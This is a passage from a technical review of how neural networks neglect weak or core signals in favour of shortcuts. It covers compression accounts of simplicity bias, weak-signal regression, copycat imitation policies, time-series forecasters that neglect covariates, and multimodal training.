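The network learned the spurious feature first and the core feature later, in largely separate groups of neurons. Neurons that had learned the spurious feature mostly continued to encode it, while others gradually developed large weights on the core coordinates. In image networks, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and found that few neurons had large weights in both cases. This separation helps explain why retraining only the last layer can make a network less dependent on a shortcut.

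They also calculated how much the shortcut slows learning of the core feature. Before the network has learned anything, every example has a gradient weight of 0.5. Once part of the network uses the spurious feature optimally, the average weight falls to $2q(1-q)$, as in the XOR model, so the core feature's gradient is multiplied by $4q(1-q)$. This factor is 0.36 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.04 when 1% are. Squared loss would give the same factor at this point, because the two features overlap in what they explain about the label.

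The losses differ in what happens to the spurious feature afterwards. Suppose that the core feature contributes $\gamma_c$ to the margin, and the spurious feature adds $\gamma_s$ on ordinary examples and subtracts it on exceptions. Under cross-entropy the loss is

$$-(1-q)\log\sigma(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-q\log\sigma(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

When $\gamma_c$ is zero, the best $\gamma_s$ is $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best $\gamma_s$ falls to half that value, not to zero, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. With 10% exceptions it falls from 2.2 to 1.1, so keeping the spurious feature still lowers the loss even after the network has learned the core one. Under squared loss, the best value is $(1-\gamma_c)(1-2q)$, which reaches zero once the core feature explains the label completely.

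Qiu and colleagues conclude that networks do not forget spurious features, but in their experiments this held only when the correlation was strong. When the spurious feature agreed with the label in about 60% of the examples, its trace in the network faded as the network learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar, however, report that the spurious feature persisted in their simulations even when it disagreed with the label in many examples.

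### Late or never

Qiu and colleagues found that their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature was right in 99% of the examples. In the XOR theorem the core feature remains suppressed, and on MNIST-CIFAR the networks did not use the photographs at all. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the number of exceptions, the examples where the spurious feature is wrong. MNIST-CIFAR has none, so a network can bring its loss close to zero with the digits alone. The XOR theorem assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare and that training stops at a particular time, whereas Qiu and colleagues kept a fixed share of exceptions and trained for longer.

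*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) changed MNIST-CIFAR so that the digit matched the label in only 95% of the pictures. Networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, then learned richer features of the photographs than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

Exceptions alone don't ensure that a network learns the core feature. The banded data of Shah and colleagues contain exceptions, but the networks never learned the bands. Those networks saw the same examples repeatedly and could memorise the exceptions, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did. When new examples keep arriving, memorising an old exception doesn't help with the next one, so the errors persist until the network learns the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues limited the data, the slower learning of the core feature led to worse final performance.

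## When neglecting a weak signal is the better choice

A model that uses an extra signal has to learn how it relates to the target, and with a limited number of examples it learns this imperfectly. If the resulting errors outweigh what the signal contributes, the model predicts better without it. A model should also ignore inputs that add nothing, such as the text in some forecasting datasets, and covariates (outside variables given to a forecaster) that are corrupted.

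### Bits for the model and bits for the labels

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice between features as a problem of compression. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a model $p$ and then use it to encode the labels. A label to which the model gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. For $N$ examples the expected length is

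$$J(p,N)=L(p)+N\;\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the model. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. Marty and colleagues propose that trained networks approximately follow it.

The description of the model is a one-time cost, while the cost of the labels grows with every example. Let model 1 be simple and model 2 complex, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their average costs per label. The complex model gives the shorter message once

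$$N > N^*=\frac{L_2-L_1}{c_1-c_2}.$$

If using a weak signal takes 5,000 extra bits of model and saves 0.01 bits per example, the two models break even at 500,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the signal would save only 1,000 bits, so the simple model is the better choice. When each model is the best possible for its inputs, the saving per example is the weak signal's conditional information. The alarm described earlier, for a 1% event, provides 0.081 bits on average. If using it also took 5,000 extra bits, it would be worth using above about 62,000 examples.

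### Coloured digits

To test this, Marty and colleagues built a benchmark from EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits. The task is to tell whether a digit is at least 5. The pictures are divided into two environments, one where low digits are green and high digits are red, and one where the colours are reversed.

In the first scenario, a quarter of the pictures come from the second environment. Colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, while shape predicts it perfectly but is harder to learn. Colour alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, so using shape can save up to 0.81 bits per example. The account predicts that networks will use colour when trained on few examples and shape when trained on many.

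Predicting where the switch happens requires a value for $L(p)$. To estimate it, Marty and colleagues shuffle every feature except one and train new networks on increasing amounts of the shuffled data. At each size they measure the loss on the next batch of examples, then add up how far these losses exceed the final loss. A feature that a network can learn from few examples therefore counts as simple.

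They then trained networks on the unaltered mixture at many dataset sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling shape starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling colour does. Across many versions of the benchmark, including those of the second scenario below, the predicted and observed switches correlated at 0.976. Noisier colours led to an earlier switch, as the formula implies. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only models that use one kind of feature.

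The speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts impressively well which one it will use when both are present. But both sides of the comparison come from the same kind of network, so the agreement does not show that the network's choice is the best one. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the savings in the main scenarios were far larger than 0.01 bits per example.

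### When more data leads to worse features

In the second scenario the two environments are equally common, so colour alone does not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape can predict the label with at most 85% accuracy. They then gave every picture a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from one set of 50 random patterns in the first environment and a different set of 50 in the second. The watermark identifies the environment, and the environment and colour together determine the label. Colour and watermark are therefore useful only in combination, like the two coins in the XOR example.

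To use the watermarks, a network has to memorise 100 patterns. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied mainly on shape. With more data they switched to the watermarks, and larger sets of patterns delayed the switch. The watermark rule is more accurate on the training distribution, but it would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns.

The two scenarios set a lower and an upper limit on the amount of data that favors the core feature. Suppose the core feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a simple shortcut and saves 0.2 bits per example, while a complex environmental cue takes another 8,000 bits and saves a further 0.05. The core feature then gives the shortest message between 10,000 and 160,000 examples. Marty and colleagues demonstrated the two limits in separate experiments, and a given task may have no such range. If the complex cue took few enough extra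 bits to describe, a network could switch from the simple shortcut to the complex cue without ever relying on the core feature.

Neglecting a weak signal acts here as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting patterns that will not hold elsewhere. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can do this. But choosing the limit requires knowing which cues will fail in deployment, and someone who knows that could often remove those cues directly.

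The choice of optimiser can have a similar effect. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, whose position indicated the digit. They trained networks with SGD and with Muon, which updates all directions equally. The SGD networks relied on the digit's shape for longer and reached a higher peak accuracy on pictures without the pixel. When the pixel was made more intense, the ranking reversed, because the pixel had become the dominant signal and the SGD networks favoured it. Learning the strongest feature first therefore helps when that feature is the core one rather than the shortcut.

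They also give an example in which the neglected directions are useless. A linear network had to map the numbers 1 to 4, presented in any of seven input formats, to the same four vectors at any of seven outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. SGD learned a shared representation with about four dimensions, which also worked for the other 35 pairings. A simplified version of Muon fitted the 14 pairings just as well but failed on the rest. It used many more dimensions and in effect memorised each pairing separately.

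### The cost of estimating weights

Linear regression gives an exact version of the trade-off. With $N$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the estimate of each weight has a variance of about $\sigma^2/N$. Every input therefore adds about $\sigma^2/N$ to the squared error of a prediction, whether or not the input is useful, and $p$ inputs add

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{N}.$$

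*Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) gives $p\sigma^2/N$ as the exact average estimation error for the training inputs. For new, normally distributed inputs, *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives $p\sigma^2/(N-p-1)$. With $p=50$ inputs and $N=1{,}000$ examples, the first formula gives 5% of the noise variance and the second gives 5.3%. With 400 inputs, they give 40% and 67%, so the first formula is reliable for new inputs only when $p$ is well below $N$.

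Neither formula applies directly to networks with more weights than examples. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studied linear models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. These models reproduced "double descent", in which the test error rises as $p$ approaches $N$ and then falls again.

Sudjianto and Burakov also work out when dropping inputs pays. Let $B$ be the extra error variance that results from leaving out $k$ of $d$ inputs. The smaller regression predicts better when

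$$N < d+1+\frac{k\,\sigma^2}{B}.$$

As in the compression formula, the main term is the penalty for using the weak inputs divided by the benefit. If 50 weak inputs together reduce error by 1% of the noise variance, and the model has one other input, the threshold is 5,052 examples.

By this argument, a forecaster should still use the event flag from the earlier example. Estimating one extra weight from 1,000 steps adds about 0.00006 to the squared error, while using the flag removes 0.0396, almost 700 times as much.

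Economists know from forecasting that leaving out a weak but real signal can improve predictions when data are limited. In *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, Clark and McCracken (2007) simulated quarterly inflation using an equation, fitted to US data, in which five business-cycle indicators affect inflation. With 80 quarters of data, a model with the indicators had a mean squared error 5.3% lower than that of a model using only past inflation. With 40 quarters, its error was 6.4% higher, even though it was the correct model.

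### Shrinking a signal instead of discarding it

A forecaster does not have to choose between using a weak signal fully and ignoring it. Let $C=p\sigma^2/N$ be the cost of estimating the weights for $p$ weak inputs, and $B$ the cost of leaving those inputs out. Take an average of the two forecasts, with weight $\alpha$ on the one without the inputs. Its extra error is

$$\alpha^2B+(1-\alpha)^2C,$$

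which is smallest at $\alpha=C/(B+C)$, where it equals $BC/(B+C)$. This is lower than both $B$ and $C$ whenever both are positive. At the break-even point, where using the inputs and ignoring them are equally good, an equal average halves the extra error.

Clark and McCracken derive this kind of weight for forecasting. In the simulation with 40 quarters, the full model did worse than the forecast from past inflation alone, but the best combination had an error 4% lower than that forecast. These gains assume that the best weight is known, and having to estimate it usually reduces them.

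Far below the break-even point, averaging a forecast that uses the weak inputs with one that ignores them is only slightly better than ignoring them. With 1,000 examples and 50 weak inputs whose combined signal is 1% of the noise variance, ignoring the inputs increases the error by 1%, using them fully increases it by 5%, and the best weighted average increases it by 0.83%. That average gives five sixths of the weight to the forecast that ignores the inputs.

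Penalties on the weights can shrink signals in a similar way. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights and makes all of them smaller, while lasso penalises their absolute values and sets many to exactly zero. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, compare both with a predictor that ignores every input. They consider signals so weak that this predictor is already close to the best possible. Ridge still beats it over a wide range of penalties, but lasso never does, because its best setting discards every input. Ridge keeps this advantage when weak inputs are added to a model that already contains strong ones. In their simulations, neural networks also predicted well with a squared penalty but not with an absolute-value one.

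A model that shrinks its weights by the right amount can appear to neglect a weak signal. According to *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015), the best ridge penalty grows as the signal weakens, until the predictions are close to zero. A network that barely responds to a very weak input may therefore be using it about as much as the data justify.

### Networks are not ideal compressors

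The banded data of Shah and colleagues are evidence that networks do not find the shortest description of their data. If they did, the compression account would justify neglect more generally. Learning the bands as well as the simple coordinate would save 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. A rule with seven bands has six boundaries instead of one, which should take at most a few hundred extra bits to describe. An ideal compressor would therefore have started using the bands after a few thousand examples. The networks instead memorised most of the exceptions, which saves nothing because storing a label in the weights takes as many bits as sending it.

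The version of the account that Marty and colleagues tested might still predict this result. They penalize a model according to how slowly a network learns it. If the networks needed more than about 4,000 examples of the bands to do better than guessing, the penalty would exceed the gain from using the bands. But the penalty would only reflect how hard the bands were for the networks to learn. Neglecting the bands would still not be sensible, since the same networks predicted better once the simple coordinate was gone.

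In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested the premise by continuing to train small recurrent networks that already solved tasks such as matching parentheses perfectly. Gradient descent with the usual penalties on the weights moved the networks away from the perfect solutions and raised their test loss. In a separate search that changed the networks by random mutations, an explicit description-length objective kept the test loss within 2% of the optimum on all six tasks. Without any penalty on the weights, the search ended with a test loss as much as 39% above the optimum. The networks became too complicated rather than too simple, so ordinary training can depart from the shortest description in either direction.

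Even an ideal compressor can neglect a useful signal for too long. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) compares two models that predict each character of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, one from the previous character and the other from the previous two. The two-character model predicted better from about the 100,000th character. By then, its early mistakes had made its total code length about 40,000 bits longer than the other model's, and it caught up only at about 310,000 characters. A method that chose the model with the shorter total code would have used the worse predictor for the roughly 210,000 characters in between.

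The delay can be large for weak signals. A common approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, adds $\frac12\log_2 N$ bits to the code length for each weight. The 50 inputs whose combined signal is 1% of the noise variance save about 0.0072 bits per example, so using them shortens the total code only above roughly 55,000 examples, although it improves prediction from about 5,000. Marty and colleagues also penalise a model for the loss from its early mistakes, so their predicted switches include the same kind of delay. If networks do switch at those points, they switch later than would be best for accuracy.

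### Rare cases with high stakes

The compression formula uses only the average saving, so it doesn't account for how much each mistake matters. Suppose the saving of 0.01 bits per example comes entirely from 1% of the examples, with 1 bit saved on each. If mistakes on those examples matter 100 times as much as other mistakes, one can multiply their loss by 100. The average saving then rises to 1 bit per example, and the crossover for a model that takes 5,000 extra bits falls from 500,000 examples to 5,000.

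However, weighting the examples adds no evidence. A set of 5,000 examples would contain only about 50 of the rare cases. These provide roughly 50 bits for selecting a rule that takes 5,000 bits to describe, so many rules would fit them equally well. A network trained on the weighted loss could fit all 50 and still get the next rare case wrong.

High stakes are therefore a reason to collect more of the rare cases or to make the rule easier to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes the rule easier to learn, because the network then has less to learn from the labelled examples. If pretraining reduced the extra bits the rule requires from 5,000 to 50, the signal would be worth using once there were 5,000 examples, even without weighting.

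## Time series: a series' own past against outside information

In most forecasting problems, the strongest signal is the series' own recent past. Temperatures, prices and sales usually change little from one step to the next, so each value correlates with the one before. Statisticians call this autocorrelation and write $\rho_h$ for the correlation between values $h$ steps apart.

The simplest way to use autocorrelation is to repeat the last observed value, which forecasters call the naive or persistence forecast. For a series with variance 1, its mean squared error $h$ steps ahead is

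$$2(1-\rho_h), \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 1-\rho_h^2$$

for the best linear forecast from the last value. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring values, as in the earlier event example, the one-step errors are 0.100 and 0.0975, so fitting a model saves only 2.5%. In a random walk, where each step adds an independent random change with mean zero, nothing beats repetition. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, describe the ideal forecast there as the last value, with an uncertainty that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

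A persistence forecast predicts no change, so it misses every turning point. If a machine is either on or off and switches once every 50 steps on average, a forecast that repeats its last state is right 98% of the time. But it is wrong at every switch, and the switches may be the only moments anyone wants to forecast.

Comparing a model with persistence makes such failures easier to see. In the event example, knowing the event barely raised the share of variance explained, but the improvement over persistence rose from 2.5% to 42%. The baseline in benchmarks is often the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. A common measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides a model's average error by that of the seasonal naive forecast on past data.

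Persistence, which repeats the last value, also becomes less accurate further ahead. If the correlation with the last value shrinks by a factor of 0.95 with each step, it is 0.49 after 14 steps. Persistence then has a mean squared error of 1.02 times the series' variance, slightly worse than always predicting the mean, and even the best forecast from the last value has an error of 0.76 times the variance. Outside information can therefore add more at long horizons, if it is available that far ahead.

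### The copycat problem

The clearest cases of excessive reliance on the past come from imitation learning, in which a network, called a policy, learns to act by imitating an expert. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's actions from the expert's observations. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so designers often give a driving policy several past frames as well. Those frames also reveal what the expert was doing a moment ago.

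Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. The expert brakes at every step until the light changes and presses the throttle at every step after that. A policy that repeats the previous action gets every action right except one. But if that policy controlled the car, the car would never move, because the previous action would always be to brake. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and a policy can easily recover them from past observations.

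The information measures introduced earlier show why a policy may learn to copy the previous action. If the expert brakes half the time and switches once in 50 steps, the previous action supplies 0.86 bits of the 1 bit needed to predict the next one, and the traffic light adds the remaining 0.14. The light alone would supply the whole bit, but the previous action may be easier to extract. During training, the previous action is a valid dominant signal. Once the policy is driving, the previous action is its own, not the expert's, so the same signal becomes a shortcut.

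Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities, leaving mainly joint positions, and trained a policy on the current and previous observations. They also trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. For a humanoid robot, the mean squared error was 0.018 for the policy's actions and 0.693 for the expert's. Policies whose actions were more predictable, relative to the expert's, tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some running robots never started to move.

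Adding the previous observation still raised the reward in five of the six tasks. For the walking robot, the reward rose from 363 to 592, well below the expert's 2,428.

To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues added an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, while the policy learns to prevent this. Because consecutive actions are similar, removing everything about the previous action from the representation would also remove much of the information about the current one. They therefore give the adversary the correct current action, so the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that the current one doesn't already provide. Combined with a general limit on how much information the representation carries, this raised the reward in all six tasks, reaching 1,296 for the walking robot. The improvement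 was not significant when the inputs were images. A later remedy, residual action prediction, trains a network on the change between actions.

Choosing by test error would have favored the wrong policy. On a hopping task, the policy trained with the adversary alone had more than ten times the ordinary policy's error in predicting the expert's next action (0.0095 against 0.0009), but it earned a reward of 683, compared with 293 for the ordinary policy.

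### Causal confusion

Copying is one form of a more general problem, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. With the dashboard covered, the policy has to learn to brake for pedestrians, so giving a policy more information can make it drive worse.

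They tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the games, the action appeared as a symbol on the screen. Policies trained on the original inputs approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, but those also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policies given the previous action had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when they played.

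These experiments made copying unusually easy because they put the previous action directly into the input. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by other researchers that used a natural history, the car's own past positions. The policy with this history predicted held-out actions better than one without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But when driving in a realistic video game, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6 respectively.

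Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested driving in a closed loop, where each action affects what the policy sees next. They started with 3,888 recorded traffic scenes, each with one second of history. They expanded these to about 9,100 by adding other destinations the car could reach, for example by turning or changing lane. Several destinations then share the same history, so continuing the past movement cannot be right for all of them.

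A planner trained only by imitation reached its destination in 51.0% of the original scenes and 20.6% of the expanded set. The planner isn't given the destination, which explains much of this drop more simply than copying does. It proposes six paths and follows the most likely one. When Zhou and colleagues made it follow the path that ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 30.8% of the expanded set. A planner that also used reinforcement learning, with the destination as an input and a reward for approaching it, succeeded in 49.6%. But it collided in 22.3% of scenes, up from 15.6%, and left the road in 26.8%, up from 8.9%. The test shows that imitation handles new destinations badly, but it doesn't separate the effect of copying from the effects of the missing input and a lack of turns in the training data.

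### Forecasters that cannot receive covariates

A similar distinction between missing and neglected information applies to covariates in forecasting. *$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) divides covariates that change over time into past covariates, such as measured temperatures, which end when the forecast begins, and known-future covariates, such as holidays and planned promotions, which extend over the forecast period.

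Many recent forecasters are foundation models, which developers train on a large collection of series and apply to new ones without retraining. For a long time, these models used only the target series' history, according to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026). Some can now process covariates together with the target. Others use a separate module to correct the forecast, or ignore covariates, according to *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026).

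Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy. Their benchmark contains 100 forecasting tasks, of which 42 have covariates that change over time. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean, over tasks, of the model's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error. On the 42 tasks, Chronos-2, a model from Amazon, scored 47.0% with covariates and 40.9% without. TabPFN-TS, which builds on a model for tabular data, scored 42.5% with covariates and 34.1% without. Covariates thus reduced error by about 10% for Chronos-2 and 13% for TabPFN-TS.

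The other seven pretrained models in the comparison accepted no covariates. If one of them misses the effect of a promotion, the cause is its design, and changing the training method would not help unless the model also received the promotion as an input. Some of these models still ranked high, including TiRex, which uses only the target's history and came second across all 100 tasks.

Newer models, including TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3.0, accept covariates. So does t0-alpha, the model that Meyer and colleagues studied in most detail. Covariates raised its skill score by 6.3 points on tasks with known-future covariates, but by only 2.7 points on tasks with past covariates alone. A past covariate can help only if it contains information about the target's future that the target's own past does not, and the model must then estimate the delay between the covariate and the target.

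### Forecasters that receive covariates and neglect them

Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested whether models can find such a delay. They gave each model 208 past steps of an artificial series and had it forecast the next 48. The covariate was an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 observed values were the correct forecast. On random walks, adding the covariate reduced Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of persistence. A model that used the covariate fully would have had an error close to zero.

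A control experiment shows that Chronos-2 can read covariates. Its forecasts were almost perfect when the covariate was an undelayed copy of the target and the model also received the covariate's future values. The model therefore failed to use the covariate when it had to match values across different times. Fine-tuning on leading covariates for unpredictable series reduced the error relative to persistence by 24%, which suggests that the architecture can learn the task at least partly, although most of the error remained. Fine-tuning on all 28 kinds of series together brought only small gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit of the architecture but concede that longer training might help.

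They also compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, which they trained on each dataset. One dataset records the flow of the Delaware River at two places about 100 miles apart, where changes at one appear at the other roughly 14 hours later. The other uses NVIDIA's share price, with the future price itself as the leading covariate.

| MASE | History only | With leading covariate | Reduction |
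|---|---|---|---|
| River: DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24.2% |
| River: Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 5.9% |
| Shares: DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62.0% |
| Shares: Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6.3% |

The river result is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks from the percentages. Chronos-2 made better use of the history, so the covariate may have had less to add, and the two models ended with almost the same error. The share-price test avoids this problem because the covariate contained the answer, and Chronos-2 still left most of its error uncorrected.

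Chronos-2 does much better with known-future covariates. In a sales example from *Chronos-2* (2025), its forecast from history alone is nearly flat, but with promotions and holidays as covariates, it follows the rises and falls in sales. Chronos-2 does better than TabPFN-TS on fev-bench, but *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026) found that TabPFN-TS did better on simple artificial tasks with covariates, especially at short horizons. The proposed reason is that TabPFN-TS learned from a wide range of synthetic regression problems.

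Pretraining data probably explain part of the neglect of covariates. Most series in the real data that Meyer and colleagues used had no covariates, so a model could learn to forecast them without using any. The researchers added synthetic series in which covariates affect the target immediately, early or late, along with decoys that carry no signal. They also raised the share of training examples from the pool with covariates in stages, from 10% to 40%, because they assumed that using covariates is the harder skill and easier to learn once a model can forecast a single series.

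Networks trained on the same dataset can also differ in how much they gain from the same covariates. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, trained five kinds of network with and without calendar features. On hourly road traffic, the features lowered the mean squared error of PatchTST from 0.383 to 0.355 and that of a standard transformer from 0.479 to 0.417. The networks received only the previous 96 hours, too short a window to include the same weekday a week earlier, so the calendar could add information. Crossformer's error was 0.540 without the features and 0.548 with them, a difference well within the variation between runs. Since the other networks gained on the same data, Crossformer may have neglected the calendar. But it also combines data from all 862 road sensors, and could perhaps have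 inferred the day from those.

### Using a covariate to plan

A forecasting model can predict accurately from a covariate and still mislead someone who wants to change that covariate. Suppose a shop lowers its prices whenever it expects a slow week. Low prices then accompany low sales in the data, and a model may predict that a price cut will reduce sales. This prediction works as long as the shop keeps pricing this way, but not when a manager sets prices for other reasons. In that case, the correlation is spurious in the sense defined earlier.

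*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 for this error. It compared the effect each model attributed to a covariate in two kinds of history: one in which a common cause drove both the covariate and the target, and one in which the covariate varied at random. The paper concludes that the models forecast associations, not the effects of interventions. Supplying the future values of the common cause should remove the error, as it does for ordinary least squares, but three of the four models still failed, each in a different way. The paper also cites earlier work in which such models responded too weakly to hypothetical inputs, and in which brief fine-tuning on synthetic data restored the size of the response.

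### When the covariates fail

Relying on covariates is also risky, since sensors break and data can arrive late. To measure this risk, Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, trained networks with covariates and then corrupted the covariates in the test data. They added noise as large as the covariate's normal variation, shifted the covariate by 3 to 24 steps, or replaced all covariates with zeros. They compared the resulting errors with a history-only floor, the error of a PatchTST network that receives no covariates.

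Their remedy, exogenous dropout, sets each covariate's entire series to zero with a probability of 0.3 at every training step and scales up the remaining covariates to compensate. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the floor for two networks on electricity prices from five markets. Negative numbers mean a lower error than the floor.

| Network | Intact | Noisy | Shifted | Missing |
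|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | −17.9% | +34.3% | +19.0% | +27.5% |
| TimeXer with dropout | −17.3% | +25.1% | +7.1% | +13.2% |
| DAG | −27.5% | +32.2% | +24.8% | +23.7% |
| DAG with dropout | −26.1% | +3.4% | −7.9% | −4.3% |

A linear forecaster shows how a useful covariate can leave a model worse off than history alone. Let the history and the covariate both have variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and let their best weights be $w_1$ and $w_2$. Adding the covariate lowers the mean squared error by $w_2^2(1-\rho^2)$. If zeros then replace the covariate, the error rises by $w_2^2$, so the forecaster ends up above the history-only floor by

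$$w_2^2-w_2^2(1-\rho^2)=w_2^2\rho^2 .$$

The reason is that a history-only forecaster would give the history a weight of $w_1+\rho w_2$. The full model assigns part of that weight to the covariate instead, and the weight on the history does not increase when the covariate fails. With $w_2=0.5$ and $\rho=0.8$, the covariate reduces the error by 0.09 when present, but losing it leaves the error 0.16 above the floor.

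For this forecaster, dropout with probability $p$ is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\frac{p}{1-p}w_2^2$ to the loss. At $p=0.3$, the covariate's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.23 and the history's weight rises. Without the covariate, the error is now only 0.033 above the floor, but the benefit of an intact covariate falls from 0.09 to 0.063. DAG lost much less of its benefit on electricity prices, possibly because a nonlinear network can recognise a covariate that is zero throughout and apply a different rule.

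The results for noisy and shifted covariates are stronger evidence for dropout than those for missing covariates, because training with dropout resembles the missing-covariate test. The floor comes from a different network, so a negative number does not prove that the covariates helped. On data from a Chilean reservoir, DAG without dropout was 8.4% better than the floor with all covariates missing, and that advantage must come from its design or training.

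Hu and Ai also built a network with a learned gate that could block the covariates, leaving only the series' history. The gate did not close when the covariates were corrupted, and DAG with dropout was more accurate on average than the gated network in all three domains they tested.

### Strong slow waves and weak fast ones

A model can also fail to learn a weak signal in a series' own past when a stronger one is present. If a series is split into waves, a forecast's total squared error is the sum of its squared errors at each frequency, and a wave of amplitude $A$ contributes $A^2/2$ to the series' variance. If electricity demand has a daily cycle with an amplitude of 10 and a faster ripple with an amplitude of 1, a forecast that omits the ripple still explains 99% of their combined variance.

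*Amplifier* (2025) derives from this difference that parameters handling low-energy waves update more slowly than those handling high-energy waves. In a linear forecaster, this is the delay described earlier for inputs with small variance. The effect depends on a wave's energy rather than its frequency. Low-frequency waves are usually learned first because trends and seasonal cycles contain most of the energy in many series.

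Transformers may have a further bias towards slow waves because attention combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, and averaging cancels rapid alternation. The average of $+1$ and $-1$ is zero, whereas the average of two neighbouring points on a slow wave is close to both. *Dualformer* (2026) argues that strong slow patterns also dominate the attention weights, so that weak fast ones fade from layer to layer. It therefore processes high frequencies in the early layers and low frequencies in the deeper ones. *FAiT* (2026) instead separates slow and fast components within the attention layers and learns how to mix them.

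Design choices other than attention also matter. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) relates frequency bias to patching, in which the transformer treats each short run of consecutive values as a single unit. It also describes conditions under which the bias is absent.

Tests by Ghoroghchian and colleagues suggest that the bias does not stop a large pretrained model from forecasting sharp changes. The sudden jumps in a sawtooth wave come from many weak, fast components. On these waves, Chronos-2's error was about 3% of the error from always predicting the historical mean, and its forecasts moved as much from step to step as the true series. But the waves repeat exactly, so a model can forecast them by copying the previous cycle. On exponential growth, which never repeats, Chronos-2's forecasts moved only about half as much from step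 to step as the true series.

A smooth forecast does not by itself show that a model has neglected a useful signal, because if the fast component is unpredictable noise, the best forecast under squared error leaves it out. Training a separate model on the fast component alone can show whether it contains a usable signal.

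## Several kinds of input: how one suppresses another

A strong signal can also limit how well a network learns from another modality (a kind of input, such as images, sound or text). A network trained on a single modality often does better than one trained on all of them.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 video clips. A network given only the video frames classified 72.6% of held-out clips correctly. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves, lowered it to 70.0%. The drop is puzzling because a network with the extra inputs could have matched the frames-only network by giving those inputs no weight.

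The joint network with sound was more accurate than the frames-only network on the training clips but less accurate on new ones, so it overfitted. The sound contained usable information, since a version that weighted the modalities' losses separately reached 74.7%. Neglect of the sound alone can't explain the drop on Kinetics, because a network that had learned the frames fully and ignored the sound would have scored 72.6%. The joint network must have learned misleading patterns from the sound, learned less from the frames, or both.

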